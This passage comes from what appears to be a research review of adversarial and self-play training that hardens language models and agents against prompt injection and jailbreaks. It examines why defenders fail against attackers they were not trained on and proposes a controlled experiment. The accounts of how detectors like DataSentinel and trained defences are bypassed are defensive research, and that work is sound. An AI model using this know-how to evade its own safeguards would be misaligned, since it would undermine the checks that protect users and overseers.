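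Two more training runs would separate the effects better. One would apply PIPETTE's defender training to the attacks from PISmith and RL-Hammer. The other would use PIPETTE-Red without its novelty reward but with the same number of tasks and attempts at each step.

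## What the cases say about overfitting to the training attacker

Most of the hardened models did much better against their training attackers than against attackers they were not trained with. Overfitting may not explain the whole difference, because an unfamiliar attacker may also succeed more often if it is stronger or works on unfamiliar tasks. Strictly, a defender has overfitted to its training attacker if training protected it more against that attacker than against an equally strong one it was not trained with, on the same kind of task.

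### Results inside and outside training

The table gives attack success rates, with the rate before training or for the previous model in brackets. "Inside" means the training attacker, or stored attacks like those used in training. The definition of success varies between rows, so the rates can't be used to rank the defenders.

| Defender | Kind of training | Training attacker | Inside | Strongest outside test | Outside |
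|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, nine rounds | Attacker and defender in turns | Nine successive attackers | Under 5% at 256 visits | Two new attackers | 81% and 91% at 512 visits; 4% and 5% at 4,096 |
| Self-RedTeam 7B | Self-play, shared weights | Itself | Near 0% | AutoDAN-turbo | 67% (75%) |
| MAGIC 7B | Co-training, separate models | Trained attacker | 9% (58%) | AutoDAN-turbo | 55% (75%) |
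| DataSentinel | Minimax | Gradient search | Near 0% missed | DataFlip | 47–99% missed |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | Fixed data | None | 5% | Nasr's search | 96% (100%) |
| Gemini 2.5 | Attacks found beforehand | Three search methods | 18% (92%) | Human contest | All 37 scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks from a self-play attacker | GPT-Red | 3.8% per attempt | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 20.0% (20.8%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Same approach | GPT-Red | 0.2% per attempt (3.8%) | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 8.5% (27.0%) |
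| ARLAS, Gemma 12B | Co-training, past attackers | Trained attacker | 34% (55%) | AgentDojo, stored attacks | 5.4% (6.3%) |
| CoER 9B | Co-training, then demonstrations | Trained attackers | 0.2% (41.3%) | GPT-5.4, two tries | 14.1% (37.4%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Attacks found beforehand | PISmith, RL-Hammer or PIPETTE-Red | – | Best of three unseen attacks | 47.5%, 27.5% or 20.0% |

A high outside rate doesn't by itself indicate overfitting, because the outside attacker may also have done better before training. A fairer measure is how far training reduced each attacker's success. If $S(A,D)$ is the success rate of attacker $A$ against defender $D$, and $D_0$ is the same model before training, the relative reduction is

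$$G(A)=1-\frac{S(A,D)}{S(A,D_0)}$$

Three of the co-trained systems have the figures needed to calculate it for both kinds of attacker.

| Defender | Reduction, training attacker | Reduction, outside attacker |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC 7B | 84% | 27% |
| ARLAS, Gemma 12B | 38% | 14% |
| CoER, co-training only | 38% | 58% |
| CoER, with demonstrations | Over 99% | 62% |

MAGIC and ARLAS show the pattern that overfitting would produce. CoER's co-training stage shows the opposite, since it helped more against GPT-5.4 than against the attacker from its own run. The gap in CoER appeared only when the agent learned to imitate teachers resisting attackers from that run, so imitation is a more likely cause than self-play. But none of these comparisons used equally strong attackers. AutoDAN-turbo had many more attempts than MAGIC's attacker, and AgentDojo's stored attacks rarely worked on Gemma even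 before training.

### Exploitability in a small game

In the same notation, a defender's exploitability is

$$\text{exploitability}(D)=\max_{A}S(A,D)-\min_{D'}\max_{A}S(A,D')$$

The first term is the best attacker's success rate against $D$. The second is the lowest such rate among the available defenders, which is the rate an equilibrium defender would have. A defender with zero exploitability may still lose often, but no available defender would have a better worst case.

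Nobody can calculate exploitability for a language model, but an invented game with three attacks and three defences illustrates the concept. The table gives the attacker's success rates.

| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| Attack 2 | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Attack 3 | 30% | 60% | 0% |

Suppose each side trains only against its opponent's latest choice. The attacker starts with attack 1, and the defender learns defence 1, which stops it. The attacker moves to attack 2, which beats defence 1 60% of the time, so the defender moves to defence 2. The attacker then moves to attack 3, the defender moves to defence 3, and the attacker goes back to attack 1. This cycle can repeat forever. If training stops just after the defender has adapted, the training attacker succeeds 0% of the time, but another of the three attacks would succeed 60% of the time.

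An equilibrium defender picks one of the three defences at random each time, so every attack succeeds 30% of the time. The defender from the cycle therefore has an exploitability of 60 − 30 = 30 percentage points.

Suppose the defender trains against all three attacks in equal proportion. Each defence then lets through 30% of attacks on average, so the defender has no incentive to keep cycling between them. If it still favours one defence, the attacker can make more use of the attack that beats that defence, which pushes the defender back towards an even mix. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in zero-sum games like this one, if each side keeps choosing its best response to everything its opponent has done so far, their average behaviour approaches equilibrium. This result applies to the average over the whole of training, so a developer who releases only the last checkpoint may be releasing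 something close to a single defence.

The final case adds attack 4, which succeeds 80% of the time against each of the first three defences, and defence 4, which limits every attack to 30%. If the training attacker never produces attack 4, defence 4 performs no better in training than the even mix, because both allow a 30% success rate. Training therefore does not favour defence 4, however many past opponents it includes. The evenly mixed defender now has an exploitability of 50 points, because attack 4 succeeds 80% of the time against it, compared with 30% against defence 4.

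If defence 4 didn't exist, attack 4 would still succeed 80% of the time, but the mixed defender's exploitability would be zero because nothing better was available. Users would be equally unsafe in both games, but better training attacks could have helped only in the game with defence 4. We can't distinguish the two situations by testing a finished model with an outside attack.

### Narrow attackers and forgotten defences

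If the gap exists because the training attacker explored too few strategies, training on more varied attacks should produce a more robust defender, all else being equal. The best evidence for this comes from He and colleagues, whose models trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks lost 15 of 160 cases, compared with 33 and 43 for the models trained on the other two collections. But the collections also differed in size and in how evenly they covered the tasks. He and colleagues also cite earlier jailbreak research in which robustness to unseen attacks depended on both the variety and the number of training attacks.

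The Go results fit this explanation only partly. The nine-round defender had seen its new attackers' strategy throughout training but had learned only particular versions of it. The early SecAlign model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. Both defenders overfitted to details of their training attacks, and training on more strategies might not have fixed that.

If defenders were instead forgetting earlier attacks, old attackers should start to succeed again against newer defenders, but in Go they didn't. The two studies that compared training with and without past opponents found that including them helped modestly, with a drop from 41% to 34% in ARLAS and from 28.1% to 25.8% in CoER. Forgetting may therefore explain some of the gap in systems that train only against the latest opponent, but probably not most of it.

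Training curves are poor evidence on this question. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to stop a strategy and rose again when the attacker found another. They interpret this as healthy learning, but the three-attack game would produce the same pattern without any progress. Their cross-play results are better evidence that the attacker wasn't just cycling through the same strategies.

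### Budgets, tasks and channels

A training attacker with too little computing power or too few attempts will miss attacks it could otherwise have found. This isn't strictly overfitting, because the same attacker would break the same defender with more resources. The Go defenders from rounds five, six and eight seemed robust until an attacker trained for longer beat them. SecPO's large gains over Meta-SecAlign also came after training on stronger attacks, though its training objective changed too.

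Two results suggest budget isn't the whole explanation. PISmith was a more successful training attacker than RL-Hammer but produced the weaker defender in three of four comparisons. In CoER, Zhang and colleagues allowed one of their co-trained attackers one, two, three or unlimited injections per run, and its success rate against the finished agent never exceeded 0.17%. GPT-5.4 reached 14% in only two tries. CoER's attackers therefore seem to have been limited more by a lack of suitable attacks than by the number of attempts.

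More co-training doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. After Zhang's team continued co-training without the teacher demonstrations, six attackers still succeeded in 15% to 31% of the runs where they could inject anything.

Hardened models may also fail because the tasks and channels are unfamiliar. If so, even the training attacker should succeed more often in new settings. This is roughly what happened when GPT-5.6 faced GPT-Red's attacks in unfamiliar settings, although OpenAI had chosen some of the test attacks for their strength. Against two of the three attack methods, Gemini 2.5 also did worse with the calendar tool, which was absent from its training, than with email.

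He et al. put the DataSentinel detector in front of a Qwen3-4B agent in AgentDojo and ran five fixed attacks. On average, the attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time with DataSentinel and 33.3% without it. Nobody had optimised these attacks to evade the detector, which had missed almost nothing in its developers' own tests. It probably did worse here because it had learned to recognise injections in short text-processing tasks, and the output of an agent's tools is quite different.

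This is a failure to generalise across settings rather than attackers, and developers can address it by training on more kinds of task. It doesn't apply to Go, because the board and rules never change, and it can't fully explain CoER's result against GPT-5.4, because the tools were familiar.

### Whether models can tell instructions from data

A more pessimistic explanation is that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, so any training attacker would leave gaps. This corresponds to the game without defence 4. It would explain why contestants broke every model in both Gray Swan contests, and why injections that merely sounded like system messages got past StruQ. Nasr and colleagues also found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked on models with prompting defences and the kinds that worked on the same models without them.

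If this explanation is right, systems that enforce the separation from outside the model should do better. CaMeL does this by having one model plan the agent's actions from the user's request alone, while another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted data. In tests by He and colleagues, CaMeL lowered the average success rate of fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 1.7% without any adversarial training, but the agent also finished fewer tasks under attack (37.1% compared with 44.5%). PIPETTE's training lowered the same attack success rate to 0.5% and raised task completion to 57.9%, so these tests don't show that separation from outside is necessary. The tests are also weak evidence about both methods because they used only fixed attacks.

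Poor separation also can't explain why Qwen3-4B's robustness depended on whose attacks it had trained on. Nor does it explain vulnerabilities in Go, which has no instructions, or jailbreaks, where the user is allowed to give instructions and the problem is what they ask for. It is more plausible as a reason some vulnerability always remains than as the main cause of the differences between training and outside tests.

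### Mistakes by the judge

Some of the gap could come from scoring, in which case it should shrink when programs or people check the outcomes. But a gap remains in Go, where the rules decide who won, and in CoER, where programs score the main tests. Nasr's team checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring.

The risk is greater for jailbreaks, where a language model usually judges whether an answer is harmful. A defender that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have overfitted to the judge, and more varied attacks or a stronger attacker might not correct that.

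### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers ran into several of these problems earlier in image classification. Early adversarial training used one-step attacks, which change an image once in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Mądry and colleagues trained a network against a one-step attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The network classified about 95% of images correctly under that attack, but none under projected gradient descent, which changes the image over many steps. A network trained against projected gradient descent classified about 46% correctly under that attack.

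Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how the one-step defence fails. The network learns to produce misleading gradients, which weaken the training attack without making the network robust, so attacks designed on other models still work. The team therefore added attacks from several other models to the training data. This helped against simple transferred attacks, but stronger transferred attacks later reduced the benefit.

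*Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) later found that one-step training could be almost as effective as many-step training if the attack started from a random point. But within one pass through the data, the model's accuracy under many-step attacks could suddenly fall to nearly zero while its accuracy under the one-step attack stayed high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and it is the closest parallel to a language model that overfits to its training attacker.

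"Robust overfitting" means overfitting to the training data, not to the training attacker. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained and tested classifiers with the same kind of attack. After a certain point, further training made the classifiers more robust on training images but less robust on new ones. Stopping training early gave about as much benefit as most of the improved training methods published by then. The equivalent test for a language model would use the training attacker on new tasks.

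Even good training against one type of attack often failed to protect against others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, attacked image classifiers with distortions such as artificial fog and snow, and found that training against one or several kinds could leave a classifier vulnerable to the rest. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, had more success by training against any change that a model of human perception rated as small. Their classifiers resisted five kinds of attack not used in training much better than earlier classifiers did. Broadening the set of allowed attacks can help, at least when researchers can describe the broader set mathematically, but nobody has a comparable description of every text that might hijack an agent.

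Scaling up has also improved robustness, but slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong set of attacks, seven years after Mądry reached 46%. They estimated that robustness would level off near 90%, partly because some attacks change an image so much that people misclassify it too.

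### Evidence that the gap can shrink

Some results suggest that self-play teaches more than how to beat one opponent. In Wallace and colleagues' experiments, self-play produced a more robust defender than training against frozen attackers did, though mostly against attacks from OpenAI's own models. Self-RedTeam halved GCG's success rate, even though GCG's suffixes look nothing like the attacks used in its training. In AdvSim2Real, the agent improved almost as much against Kimi-K3 as against its training attackers.

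Larger models may also generalise better from the same attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol were about equally robust to GPT-Red, but Sol, the flagship, resisted outside attacks much better. Self-RedTeam's 14B model gained more than its 7B model against AutoDAN-turbo. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size.

Training also becomes more varied with scale, because a large developer can use more defenders, tasks and kinds of attack. None of the small co-trained systems used nearly as wide a range of tasks as GPT-Red, so their failures are weak evidence about what self-play can achieve at its best.

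Astra's results are encouraging, but whether the gap between the Gray Swan and GPT-Red rates shrank depends on the measure. From Sol to Astra, the difference fell from about 23 percentage points to 8, while the ratio rose from about 7 to 40. Neither figure is a clean measure of overfitting, because the two tests count attempts differently. The large fall in the Gray Swan rate matters more to users than either figure. For developers who want to predict outside robustness from internal tests, the rising ratio suggests that GPT-Red's success rate has become less informative.

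### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The missing experiment would give fresh attackers the same budget against defenders that differ only in how they trained. Researchers could start with one model and make five versions of it, trained on:

- ordinary tasks without attacks
- a fixed set of attacks
- attacks from an attacker trained beforehand
- attacks from the latest co-trained attacker
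- attacks from current and past co-trained attackers

All five would get the same tasks, rewards and number of updates. The researchers would also report the compute used for attackers, because co-training might do better simply by using more.

They would then train new attackers separately against each finished defender, with the same number of queries and the same computing time. These attackers should start from a different base model, unlike the fresh attacker in CoER, and practise first on easier versions of their targets, as the Go attackers did. The original training attacker should get the same extra budget for comparison. Several further tests would help distinguish between the explanations.

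| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Fresh attackers beat the self-play defender, but the training attacker fails with the same budget | Overfitting to the training attacker |
| The training attacker does as well as the fresh ones once it has more budget | Too small a training budget |
| Attackers saved early in training succeed again | Forgotten defences |
| Both kinds of attacker succeed mainly with new tools | Unfamiliar tasks or channels |
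| New attackers keep succeeding after repeated retraining on varied attacks | No reliable way to separate instructions from data |
| The gap closes when people check the outcomes | Judging errors |

The self-play defender would also have to resist the fresh attackers better than the fixed-data defender does. If the attackers succeeded against both at about the same rate, co-training would have added little except resistance to the attacker used in training.

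CoER comes closest to this design because Zhang and colleagues tested one frozen attacker against agents trained in several ways, but that attacker came from CoER's own training. They also trained an attacker further against the final agent, but they don't report an equivalent attack on the fixed-template agent, which would have given the most useful comparison.

The experiment also needs to measure usefulness. In Zhang's tests, a defender trained with another co-training method, one designed to resist jailbreaks, was hijacked in 2.4% of the adaptive cases. But it finished only 7.6% of ordinary tasks, so its low hijacking rate is weak evidence of robustness.

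A study comparing defenders would need more than the 40 tasks used for PIPETTE's adaptive attacks. It would need about 290 per defender to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 20%, assuming independent results. It would also need several repeats of each training run to account for random variation. This would be expensive but feasible for a small model. CoER's co-training stage ran on 56 GPUs, and its adaptive test already has 1,187 cases.
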